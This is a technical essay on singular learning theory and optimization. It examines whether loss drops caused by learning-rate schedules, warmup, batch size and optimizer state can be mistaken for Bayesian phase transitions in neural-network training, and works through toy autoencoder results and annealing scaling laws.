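# Learning-rate schedules, warmup and optimizer state as confounds in reading training stages as phase transitions

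## Bayesian phase transitions, training stages and optimizers: the basic concepts

Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. The theory predicts that a Bayesian learner's beliefs about the parameters can change abruptly as data come in, rather than sharpening gradually. In such a change, called a Bayesian phase transition, most of the probability moves from one region of parameter space to another within a modest range of sample sizes.

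Networks in ordinary training also change abruptly. The error can stay nearly flat for thousands of steps, then drop and level off again, and sometimes the network gains a new ability when the error drops. A training stage is the part of a run between visible changes like these, whatever causes them. Since 2023, several groups have interpreted training stages as traces of Bayesian phase transitions. But people also vary the step size on a schedule during training, and most training algorithms carry running averages of past gradients from one step to the next. Both can change the shape of a training curve even when the network isn't moving to a new solution, so both are confounds when identifying stages from these curves.

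### Loss, posterior and the local learning coefficient

A neural network computes an output from an input using a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Together they form a point w in a space with one dimension per parameter. The loss is the network's average error at w. In the statistical setting, the network assigns a probability to each possible observation, and the error on one observation is the negative logarithm of that probability. The empirical loss Lₙ(w) is the average error over the n available examples, and the population loss L(w) is the average over everything the source of the data could produce.

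Ordinary training searches for a single w with a low loss. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all values of w. It begins with a prior φ(w), and after n examples it holds a posterior, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives in this form:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w)) φ(w)

The inverse temperature β multiplies the log-likelihood, and textbook Bayesian inference sets β = 1. Because n and β enter as a product, doubling β has nearly the same effect as doubling the amount of data. The exponential also makes small differences in loss matter more as n grows. If one parameter setting has a loss 0.01 lower than another, with equal priors and β = 1, its posterior density is 2.7 times the other's when n = 100 and about 22,000 times the other's when n = 1,000.

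The posterior probability of a region also depends on its volume, not just on the density at each point. A slightly worse parameter setting can therefore hold more of the posterior than an excellent one if the loss stays low over a larger region around it. Neural networks have many such regions. For instance, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. A parameter setting is degenerate if moving away from it in some directions has little or no effect on the loss.

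Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, put a number on degeneracy by asking how fast the room disappears as one becomes stricter about the loss. Take a local minimum w* and a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The constant c and the multiplicity m, a whole number, matter less. In simple cases m is 1, and cutting the tolerance by a factor of ten then divides the volume by 10^λ.

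In one of their examples, the loss is w₁² + w₂², a round bowl, and the volume shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ = 1. In another, the loss is w₁²w₂⁴ and the volume shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. A tenfold stricter tolerance then removes less than half of the volume. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution when the permitted error halves. A solution with a low λ is therefore simple in the sense that it takes little precision to write down. In a model without degeneracy, λ equals d/2, half the number of parameters, at every minimum. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states that λ in a singular model is at most d/2 and often less.

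The LLC, λ, is easy to confuse with curvature. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it gives the curvature h in the direction where the loss curves most steeply. For a one-parameter loss ½hw², the parameter values with loss within ε of the minimum fill an interval of width 2√(2ε/h). Increasing h a hundredfold makes the interval ten times narrower, but its width still shrinks as ε^(1/2), so λ stays at ½. Both w⁴ and a perfectly flat loss have zero curvature at the minimum, but λ is ¼ for w⁴ and 0 for the flat loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the rank of the Hessian, which can be used to count flat directions but cannot distinguish a quartic direction from a truly flat one. The distinction matters because a posterior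 at large n depends mainly on λ, while a training step depends on h.

### Free energy and the critical sample size

The free energy of a region U is the negative logarithm of its unnormalised posterior mass. With β = 1,

Fₙ(U) = −log ∫_U exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. For large n Watanabe proved that, around a local minimum w*,

Fₙ(U) = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + terms that stay bounded

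or, keeping what usually matters, F = nL + λ log n.

A rough argument explains the log n term. At sample size n, the posterior gives nearly equal weight to settings whose losses are within about 1/n of the minimum, and little weight to those with higher losses. The mass of the region is therefore about exp(−nL) times the volume of settings within 1/n of the minimum, which is V(1/n) ≈ c · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ log n − log c. The curvature of the basin affects only c, so it contributes only a constant.

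Now compare two regions. Region A has the higher loss and the lower λ; region B fits better but is less degenerate. Write ΔL for the loss that B saves and Δλ for the extra complexity it costs. B has the lower free energy once n·ΔL exceeds Δλ·log n. The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side only as its logarithm. So, if the two solutions differ enough in complexity, A holds more probability at small n and B must overtake it. The crossing comes at the critical sample size n*, where

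n*/log n* = Δλ/ΔL

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) obtain the same condition for agents that learn from rewards, with the loss replaced by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. They caution that a different prior can delay or remove the transition, which also applies to the original result.

Models without degeneracy, called regular models, do not behave this way. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares them with singular models. A regular model's posterior settles into a bell curve around one best setting, with variance that shrinks as 1/n, and has no second region to jump to. Near a transition, a singular model's posterior has two humps, each with about half of the mass at the crossing.

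### Pentagons and hexagons in a small autoencoder

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked through a case small enough to check by hand. Their network is an autoencoder, which means that it must reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. Six numbers go in, two pass through the middle, and six come out:

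f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each data point has six entries. One of them, chosen at random, has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the rest are zero.

Each column of W is an arrow in the plane and stands for one of the six inputs. The low-loss solutions are regular polygons. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon, and the network does not reconstruct the sixth input. In the 6-gon, all six inputs have an arrow, and the loss is lower, at 0.04819 compared with 0.06874 for the 5-gon.

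The 6-gon also has the higher λ, 8.5 against 7 for the 5-gon. For solutions as well-behaved as these, λ is half the number of directions in which movement raises the loss. The 6-gon can rotate without raising the loss, which leaves 17 of the 18 directions constrained, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The 5-gon can also rotate, and the two coordinates of its unused arrow and the matching bias can vary within limits. This leaves 14 constrained directions, so λ = 7.

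The gap in loss is 0.02055 and the gap in λ is 1.5, so the free energies cross where

0.02055 · n = 1.5 · log n

which gives n ≈ 445 if one drops the constant terms. The switch is less abrupt than the word "jump" suggests. With only these two regions in play, the share of the 5-gon falls from nine-tenths to one-tenth between about n = 312 and n = 570.

Chen and colleagues report 601 instead because they keep a constant, most of which they assume comes from the prior. Their prior is a bell curve around zero, which penalises large parameters by half their squared length. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so this adds 2.75 to its side of the balance and moves the crossing up by about a third. To test the prediction, they sampled from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which visits parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability, and sorted the samples by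 polygon shape. When they averaged over ten datasets at each sample size, the 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between n = 600 and n = 700.

The close agreement depends on a factor of one half. The probability model printed in the paper is exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), whose negative logarithm is half the squared error, but the paper's loss L and tabulated values use the full squared error. Using the printed model halves the gap in loss to 0.010275. The crossing then moves to n ≈ 1,010 without the constant and n ≈ 1,317 with it, roughly double the earlier figures and far outside the range in which the samples switched.

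The sampler may have used the whole squared error, in which case theory and experiment agree and the only mistake is in a printed formula. Or it may have used the likelihood as printed, as the description of the sampling implies, in which case the predicted location of the transition is off by a factor of about two and the match at 601 is a coincidence. The closeness of the match favors the first explanation, but not decisively, because the constant omits any contribution from curvature. In either case the samples show that the transition exists, but it is less certain how well F = nL + λ log n, plus a guess at the constant, can locate it.

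### Staircases in training and the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also trained the autoencoder by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of taking small steps downhill on the loss. One set of runs started near a 4-gon, which makes a run likely to pass through several solutions with high loss. A second set of 400 runs started from random samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss curves had plateaus at the loss values of known polygons. The estimated λ rose at each drop from one plateau to the next, a pattern they named "opposing staircases". The pattern appears in every run they show that started near a 4-gon and had a transition, including seven from a batch of 30 random seeds. They report a single learning rate of 0.005 for these runs, so a learning-rate schedule cannot account for the pattern.

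From this they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that whenever training moves from one solution to another, a Bayesian phase transition exists between the same two solutions. A Bayesian transition, however, may have no counterpart in training, for instance if a high ridge of loss separates the two regions. The 5-gon to 6-gon transition is an example, since they never saw it happen under gradient descent.

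For most of the observed training transitions, the free energy curves cross as the hypothesis requires. Two transitions between highly degenerate 4-gons remained undecided because their crossings would fall at small n, where constants dominate and the formula is unreliable.

When the loss falls, the main condition for a Bayesian antecedent is that λ rises, so a run with falling loss and rising estimates of λ has already passed most of this test. That is good evidence in the autoencoder, where one can look at the weights and see the polygon change. Nobody has a catalogue of solutions for a large network, and any artefact that lowers the loss while raising the estimate would also pass.

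The hypothesis also leaves open when a transition occurs during training. In one observed transition, runs move from a 4-gon with one positive bias to the 5-gon. The Bayesian crossing between the two lies at n ≈ 380, or 327 without constants, but the runs used a fixed set of 1,000 examples. By the free energy formula, the 5-gon therefore already had more posterior weight than the 4-gon when training began, yet the runs stayed on the 4-gon's plateau for some time before leaving it. Since the sample size was constant, it cannot have triggered the departure.

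Elliott and colleagues found opposing staircases in a different system, an agent that learns to walk to a piece of cheese in a grid. Regret fell in steps while the estimated λ rose in steps. In the last stage of every run, the estimate drifted slowly down although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. To connect this with the theory, they take n to be the number of episodes used so far in training, which is the batch size times the number of steps. They acknowledge that nobody has yet characterised the relation between the posterior and the distribution of results from gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues, who divided the training of small transformers into stages by the plateaus of the LLC curve, likewise write that the general connection "remains to be understood".

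The term "phase transition" is used both for changes in a Bayesian posterior and for jumps during training. *Math for AI safety* says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for gradient descent, yet it also uses the term for jumps in the estimated λ during training. Elliott and colleagues use it in both senses. A Bayesian phase transition is a claim about a posterior that one can prove or check by sampling, whereas a jump in a training curve is an observation whose cause still has to be found.

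Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the timing of transitions from the free energy, with little success. The paper used a law from chemistry in which reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. If the law carried over, the logarithm of the time a transition takes should vary linearly with the change in free energy. The first test used grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training data. Of 500 small networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and these showed a trend in the expected direction, but the fit was poor. On 60 polygon autoencoders, the sign of the slope depended on the method for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada called that result inconclusive. The weak results are not very surprising, because in chemistry the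 rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the difference in free energy between them does not determine.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, distinguish more clearly between sample size and training time. In their account, λ ranks the competing solutions by posterior mass on a fixed dataset, and the optimizer's dynamics govern when a run moves from one to the other. Separating these roles seems right, and it means that any explanation of when a stage begins must include the optimizer.

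### Optimizers and schedules

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, each step uses a small random batch of examples to compute a noisy gradient gₜ and moves against it:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜgₜ

The learning rate, or step size, at step t is ηₜ. Sharpness limits how large it can be. In plain gradient descent on a bowl with curvature h, a step with η larger than 2/h overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started.

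SGD has no memory apart from the parameters themselves. Momentum adds one, in the form of a running sum uₜ of past gradients:

uₜ = μuₜ₋₁ + gₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜuₜ

A common value of μ is 0.9. If the gradient stays the same for a while, the sum builds up to ten times the gradient, and after the gradient changes, the old direction takes about ten steps to fade.

Adam, the optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014 and that, with its variants, became standard for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter. One follows the gradient and the other its square:

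mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Both start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them:

m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

and then takes the step

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ · m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ have nothing to do with the inverse temperature β, in spite of the notation. With the usual defaults, 0.9 and 0.999, the first average reaches back about ten steps and the second about a thousand. The division by √v̂ₜ gives every parameter its own effective step size: one with a steady gradient moves by about ηₜ per step, whether that gradient is large or small. The quantities that an optimizer carries from step to step, u in the case of momentum and m and v in the case of Adam, make up the optimizer state. Two runs with identical parameters but different optimizer states will take different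 next steps.

The learning-rate schedule sets ηₜ over a run. Most schedules for large networks begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak, often linearly over the first few hundred or few thousand steps. Three designs are common after warmup.

A step schedule holds the learning rate constant and cuts it at chosen moments, typically by a factor of ten. A cosine schedule lowers it smoothly along half a wave. For a run of T steps with a warmup of T_w steps,

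ηₜ = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π(t − T_w)/(T − T_w)))

The decline is slow at both ends and fastest in the middle. The formula includes T, the planned length of the run, so T affects the learning rate throughout. With no warmup and a final rate of zero, the learning rate at step 10,000 is half its peak in a run of 20,000 steps and 85% of its peak in a run of 40,000. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final stretch, so one can decide late in the run when to stop.

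None of these quantities appears in the free energy, which depends on the sample size n, the inverse temperature, the loss, the prior and the choice of region. Elliott and colleagues connect the free energy to training by setting n to the number of episodes used so far, but this doesn't include the learning rate either. Suppose two runs see the same supervised data in the same order, but one has half the learning rate of the other. At every step, both runs have the same n and the same free energies. If the run with the lower learning rate reaches a stage twice as late, the free energy cannot explain the delay.

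Theories of SGD itself do include the step size. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) models SGD at small learning rates as a continuous random motion and derives a pull towards more degenerate parts of the set of minima. Cullen and colleagues point out that noisy SGD with a constant step often resembles sampling from a posterior at some temperature. If that approximation holds, the learning rate could enter the Bayesian theory through β, but most schedules do not keep the step constant.

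So an event whose timing follows the learning-rate schedule or the timescale of the optimizer's memory needs an explanation from outside the free energy. The network may still have moved to a different solution, since a change in learning rate can trigger a transition that has a Bayesian antecedent. Or the solution may be the same and only appear different under training noise. Interpreting a training stage therefore requires knowing what set its timing and whether the network ended with a different solution.

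## How lowering the learning rate makes the loss drop

Lowering the learning rate can make the loss drop sharply while the network stays at the same solution, because it reduces the effect of noise in SGD's gradients. At a constant learning rate, this noise pushes the parameters away from the minimum as fast as the average gradient pulls them back, so the loss settles somewhat above its minimum. This excess is called the noise floor. A smaller learning rate makes the random pushes smaller, so the loss settles lower. People call this annealing because it resembles slow cooling.

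### The noise floor of a single parameter

Take one parameter w with loss ½hw², so that the minimum is at 0 and the curvature is h. The true gradient is hw, and the batch adds a random error with mean zero and variance s². One step of SGD gives

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)wₜ − ηsξₜ

where ξₜ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of w shrinks by the factor 1 − ηh at each step and goes to zero if η is below 2/h. The variance V of w does not go to zero, because each step multiplies it by (1 − ηh)² and then adds fresh noise:

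Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)²Vₜ + η²s²

The two effects balance at

V = η²s²/(1 − (1 − ηh)²) = ηs²/(h(2 − ηh))

The average excess loss is ½hV, so

noise floor = ηs²/(2(2 − ηh))

which is roughly ηs²/4 when ηh is small. The curvature nearly cancels. A steep direction holds w closer to the minimum, but each unit of distance costs more there.

With h = s² = 1, the floor is 0.0263 at η = 0.1 and 0.0025 at η = 0.01. After the cut, the gap between the expected excess loss and the new floor shrinks by the factor (1 − ηh)² per step. At η = 0.01, about 37% of the gap is left after 50 steps, so the expected excess loss is 0.0112. It is 0.0037 after 150 steps and 0.0027 after 250. On a plot, the excess loss falls by nine-tenths and levels off, as it might at the end of a training stage, but the minimum is still at 0, the curvature is still 1 and λ is still ½.

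*Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) used this noisy quadratic model to study other settings that affect the floor. Averaging the gradient over B examples divides the floor by B, so a larger batch lowers the loss much as a smaller learning rate does. Momentum with coefficient μ raises the floor by a factor of about 1/(1 − μ), or ten for μ = 0.9.

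They also considered a running average of the parameters. If training continues at η = 0.1 but one measures the loss at a running average of w with a decay rate of 0.99, their formula gives a floor of 0.0023, slightly lower than after the tenfold cut in learning rate. Only the point at which one measures the loss has changed, not the training run.

### Many directions: a fast drop with a long tail

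The curvature of a network's loss varies widely across directions. In a direction with curvature h, the excess loss approaches its new floor over about 1/(2ηh) steps, so it adjusts faster where the curvature is higher. The total loss is the sum over all directions.

Zhang and colleagues chose curvatures of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10,000, which roughly matched their estimates for a convolutional image network. They set the noise variance in each direction equal to its curvature, a relation that held closely in that network and moderately well in a transformer. If every direction has reached its floor at η = 0.1 and the learning rate then falls to 0.01, the formulas above give a total floor of about 0.247 before the cut and 0.024 after it, for a batch size of one. About an eighth of the drop comes in the first 50 steps, 36% within 500, 59% within 5,000 and 82% within 50,000, so each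 tenfold increase in steps over this range adds about 23 percentage points.

The loss therefore drops steeply, then keeps declining for a very long time. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) gives the general rule that error in one direction decays exponentially, while power laws appear when the error is spread over many directions. So neither the sharp corner nor the slow improvement after it requires the model to find a new solution.

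### An annealing law for language models

Real networks are not quadratic bowls, so it is an empirical question whether the schedule predicts their loss. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula for the validation loss of a language model at every step t of a run:

L(t) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ is the sum of all learning rates up to step t. It stands for the total distance travelled, and the loss falls as a power of it. S₂ measures how much the learning rate has come down, with some delay. To compute it, one keeps a running quantity m that fades at each step and grows with each reduction of the learning rate:

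mᵢ = ρmᵢ₋₁ + (ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ)

S₂ is the sum of the mᵢ so far. With ρ = 0.999, the value used in all the experiments, a single reduction takes effect over roughly a thousand steps. The constants L₀, A, C and α come from fitting the formula to measured curves.

Tissue and colleagues trained a model with 594 million parameters for 20,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate of 0.0002 and once with a cosine schedule. The fit to both curves was

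L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

and it explained more than 99.9% of the variance. One can use it to compare the two terms. At step 20,000 of the constant run, S₁ is 4 and the predicted loss is 2.828. Another 1,000 steps at the same rate lower it by 0.005. If the learning rate instead falls at once to a tenth, the predicted loss drops by 0.047 over those 1,000 steps, about nine times as much. Nearly all of that comes from S₂.

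They then used the same constants to predict 60,000-step runs under schedules not used in the fit, with a mean error of about 0.2%. In the fitted runs, the learning rate never rose after warmup, but one of the new schedules raised and lowered it repeatedly. The loss rose and fell with the learning rate, as the formula predicts. This reversal is good evidence for a noise floor, because if the network had reached a better solution, there would be no obvious reason for it to lose that solution each time the learning rate rose.

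S₂ needs a delay because, in runs where the learning rate changed direction, the loss turned later than the learning rate did. They suspected Adam's average of squared gradients, but changing its decay rate β₂ from 0.95 to 0.99 or 0.999 made almost no difference, and they left the cause open. A plausible cause is that, as in the noisy quadratic, each direction needs time to reach its new floor, and more time when the learning rate is low. That fits their finding that the delay was longer when the learning rate fell and then rose than when it rose and then fell. Part of this difference also comes from S₁, which keeps growing and lowering the loss.

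### Power laws in place of a fixed delay

In the annealing law, the benefit of a single learning-rate cut approaches its full value exponentially. The many-direction argument suggests a longer tail, and Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) found one in experiments with a single large cut, reported in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*. They compared a run whose learning rate had been lowered with a constant-rate run at the point where both had the same learning-rate sum. The run with the lowered rate had a lower loss, by an amount roughly proportional to the reduction in its learning rate. A floor of ηs²/4 also falls in proportion to the reduction in η.

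For a closer fit they replaced C·S₂ with a sum over all past reductions k:

Σₖ B(ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) · [1 − (1 + c·ηₖ^(−a)·Sₖ(t))^(−b)]

Sₖ(t) is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t, and B, a, b and c are fitted constants. Each cut in the learning rate eventually lowers the loss by B times the size of the cut. The bracketed term starts near zero and approaches one along a power law, so the last part of the drop in loss happens slowly.

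Luo and colleagues fitted both laws to a few runs with constant, cosine and two-stage schedules, then predicted the loss under schedules not used in the fit, including two WSD schedules. The prediction errors are percentages of the loss.

| Model size | Multi-power law: mean error | worst error | Annealing law of Tissue and colleagues: mean error | worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
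| 100 million | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 400 million | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The power-law version is better throughout, though the simpler law is already close. The WSD result matters most here because the sharp final drop in a WSD run looks much like a phase transition, yet both laws predicted it from runs with other schedules.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this transfer in both directions with a modified annealing law in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*. On models of 50 to 500 million parameters, the law fitted to WSD runs predicted the loss of cosine runs with mean errors of 0.23% to 0.46%. When fitted to cosine runs, it predicted WSD loss less accurately, with errors of 0.41% to 0.80%.

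### A sharp drop with only one minimum

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, derived a similar law from theory instead of guessing its form. In kernel regression, the model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights. The loss is therefore a quadratic bowl. Li and colleagues measure time t by the learning-rate sum, and the excess loss is then, up to constant factors,

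(limit set by model size) + e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − z)·[e(z) + σ²]·r(z) dz

The term e(t) is the error that training without noise would still have at time t. The integral adds up the noise. The amount training added at each earlier time z is proportional to r(z), the learning rate divided by the batch size, and to the sum of the remaining error and the noise variance σ² in the data. K(t − z), called the forgetting kernel, is the share of that noise still present at time t.

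The shape of K depends on the curvatures. Noise in a direction with curvature h fades as exp(−2ht). If the j-th largest curvature is proportional to j^(−q), with q > 1, the sum over all directions fades as t^(−(2 − 1/q)). With q = 2, this sum fades as t^(−1.5), but if noise injection stopped entirely, the accumulated noise would fade only as t^(−0.5), so t would have to grow a hundredfold for the remaining noise to fall to a tenth.

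This also explains why a schedule can't simply cut the learning rate to zero. A low learning rate adds less noise, but it also makes old noise fade more slowly. At zero, the parameters stop changing and keep the noise they already have.

In simulations of this model, the loss under a WSD-like schedule fell more slowly than under a cosine schedule during the constant phase, then dropped much more sharply once the decay began. Language models show the same pattern. But this model has fixed features and a single basin, so it has no second solution to move to. A sharp drop during learning-rate decay is therefore not by itself evidence of a Bayesian phase transition.

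The law also applies to real language models. Li and colleagues fitted it to runs in which the learning rate fell in two steps, and it closely matched the loss curves of models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters under cosine and WSD schedules. It is almost mathematically equivalent to the multi-power law, so it provides a mechanism for that law's long tail.

Two later papers, *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026), agree on which schedule gives the lowest final loss in models of this kind. For easy tasks the learning rate should fall from the start, and for hard ones it should stay at the highest stable value until a short final decay. Li, Wang and colleagues call the switch between these two schedules a phase transition, but they mean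 a change in the best schedule, not in a posterior. Bordelon and Mori also separated the excess loss into the part still to be learned and the part due to noise. On hard tasks, the long constant phase mainly reduced the part still to be learned, and the final decay removed the noise. So the network does most of its learning while the loss curve looks flat, and the drop at the end comes mostly from removing noise. Bordelon and Mori present this as an alternative to explaining WSD by a valley-shaped loss landscape.

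### How large the gain is

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, measured the gain from annealing directly. Diffusion language models produce text by gradually cleaning up a corrupted sequence instead of writing one token after another. The experiment compared runs at a constant learning rate with runs in which the learning rate fell to zero over the last 20% of training. Annealing improved the loss by 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.138%, in models with 25 and 85 million parameters. The gain was about the same for different batch sizes and training lengths, and the best settings for learning rate and batch size hardly changed.

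The same factor held for models with 3 and 10 billion parameters, but this evidence is weaker because those models had only annealed runs. Von Rütte and colleagues had to estimate the unannealed loss by extending the part of each loss curve from before the decay began.

Tissue and colleagues' fit gives a gain of similar size. Under their formula, lowering the learning rate from 0.0002 to zero reduces the loss by at most 0.082, or 2.9% of a loss of 2.83. But they found that the absolute gain grows with model size and with the length of the annealing phase, whereas the other group's constant percentage implies that it shrinks slightly as models get larger, since larger models have lower losses. The two studies differ in the kind of model, the optimizer and how the learning rate was chosen, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

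We would expect a near-constant gain if annealing mostly removes noise. If annealing usually triggered a particular new ability, the gain should depend on whether the network was ready for it, and therefore on the length of training. But this argument concerns the average loss, and an ability that affects few tokens could appear or disappear within the ±0.138% range.

### Departures from the predicted curve

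A fitted law of this kind predicts the loss curve if nothing but the schedule acts, which makes it useful as a control in experiments. The schedule is enough to explain a drop that the law predicts, while a drop that it misses may have another cause. Either inference can be wrong, because a predicted drop may also have another cause and the law may miss a drop that the schedule did produce.

Some departures from the predicted loss have ordinary causes. Each fit of the annealing law holds for only one peak learning rate, batch size and warmup length, and Wang and colleagues criticise the law for breaking down when the batch size changes. Its predicted loss can also keep falling after the learning rate is almost zero, when the parameters can hardly move. Luo and colleagues report deviations in long runs and at high peak learning rates. None of these laws models the loss during warmup, so they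 provide no expected curve for the very start of training.

The effect of a given learning rate also depends on the size of the weights. In many networks, normalisation layers cancel the scale of a weight matrix, so a step of a given size changes the output less when the weights are large. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares two versions of the functional law, one using the scheduled learning rate and one using the learning rate relative to the weight norm. The second had the lower error on nine of ten runs. Under a training method that directly controls the size of updates, its error was up to 5.6 times lower for a cosine schedule and 20 times lower for a WSD schedule. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts the multi-power law in the same way. A run can therefore depart from a law based on the schedule alone just because its weights have grown.

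The opposite mistake, missing a real change because the fitted terms can absorb it, is harder to notice. A mean error of 0.2% on a loss of 2.8 is about 0.006. If a network learned something that lowered its loss by 0.5 on 1% of tokens, the average would fall by only 0.005, which is less than that error. A sudden change of that size might still show up as a kink in the curve, but the fit would hide a gradual one.

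The fitted law can hide larger changes as well. In the theory of Li and colleagues, the smooth power law for learning is a sum of many separate parts of the task, each learned at its own rate. If a falling learning rate regularly triggered a real change in the solution, that change would also occur in the annealed runs used for fitting and would make the constant C or B larger. The law would then predict the drop on new schedules even though its explanation of the drop was wrong.

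A smooth term can fit a real change in what a network is learning. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained language models on text and then switched to data with images. They modeled the effect of the switch with a term that grows as 1 − (1 + x)^(−b), where x is proportional to the amount of new data. Luo and colleagues use the same function for the effect of a cut in the learning rate. The fit was good, with typical errors of 0.0015 to 0.0084 on held-out runs, although it excluded the first moments after the switch. The curve therefore had the shape of fading noise even though the network was learning from a new kind of data. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) notes more generally that the learning of new features, noise and the schedule evolve together, so their separate roles are hard to identify from the loss curve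 alone.

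## Lowering the learning rate compared with a temperature transition of the posterior

People call lowering the learning rate "cooling" because gradient noise shakes the parameters much as heat shakes gas molecules, and smaller steps shake them less. A Bayesian posterior also has a temperature, and lowering it can move most of the probability from one solution to another. So if SGD behaves like sampling from a posterior, a drop in the loss during learning-rate decay could reflect a Bayesian phase transition and not just a lower noise floor.

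### Learning rate over batch size

The noise in training depends on the batch size B as well as the learning rate η. In *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) expressed this as a noise scale, η(N/B − 1), where N is the number of training examples. When B is much smaller than N, this is close to ηN/B. If only the noise scale matters, making the batch five times larger should then have the same effect as dividing the learning rate by five.

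They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with three schedules. One divided the learning rate by five at several fixed points in training. Another kept the learning rate constant and multiplied the batch size by five at the same points. A hybrid increased the batch size at the first point and cut the learning rate at the later ones. The three loss curves were almost identical when plotted against passes through the data, with marked drops at the first two points where the schedules changed. The run with learning-rate decay took about 80,000 updates and reached 94.3% test accuracy, while the run with growing batches took about 29,000 and reached 94.4%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, two runs with decay reached 78.7% and 77.8%, and two that replaced the first cut with a tenfold increase in batch size reached 78.1% and 76.8%.

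The drops therefore don't require smaller steps, so the loss can't have fallen only because a smaller η satisfied the stability limit 2/h. The evidence that lower noise caused the drops is a little weaker than it looks, because a batch five times larger also means a fifth as many steps per pass. The sum of the learning rates over a pass then falls to a fifth, as it does under decay. Even if lower noise did cause the drops, the network could have stayed in the same solution or settled into a different one.

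Adam changes how the learning rate trades off against batch size. It divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, and when noise makes up most of the gradient, doubling the batch shrinks this divisor by a factor of √2 and lengthens the steps. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces each halving of the learning rate with a division by √2 and a doubling of the batch. In language models with 150 to 600 million parameters, this closely matched cosine decay. With an initial batch of 256 sequences, the largest model ended at a loss of 2.688, compared with 2.690 under cosine decay. Quadrupling the batch at a constant learning rate did worse, as the paper's theory predicts, because the effective steps keep growing. With very large batches, neither batch-growing schedule matched cosine decay.

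Smith and colleagues found that a one-for-one swap also worked for Adam, but they compared test accuracy on a small image task, and that comparison may be too coarse to show the difference.

For plain SGD, η/B also stops being the right measure at large batch sizes. According to *On the different regimes of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), it controls training only below a critical batch size, which grows with the size of the training set. In *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), the measured temperature rose with the learning rate but did not consistently rise or fall with batch size.

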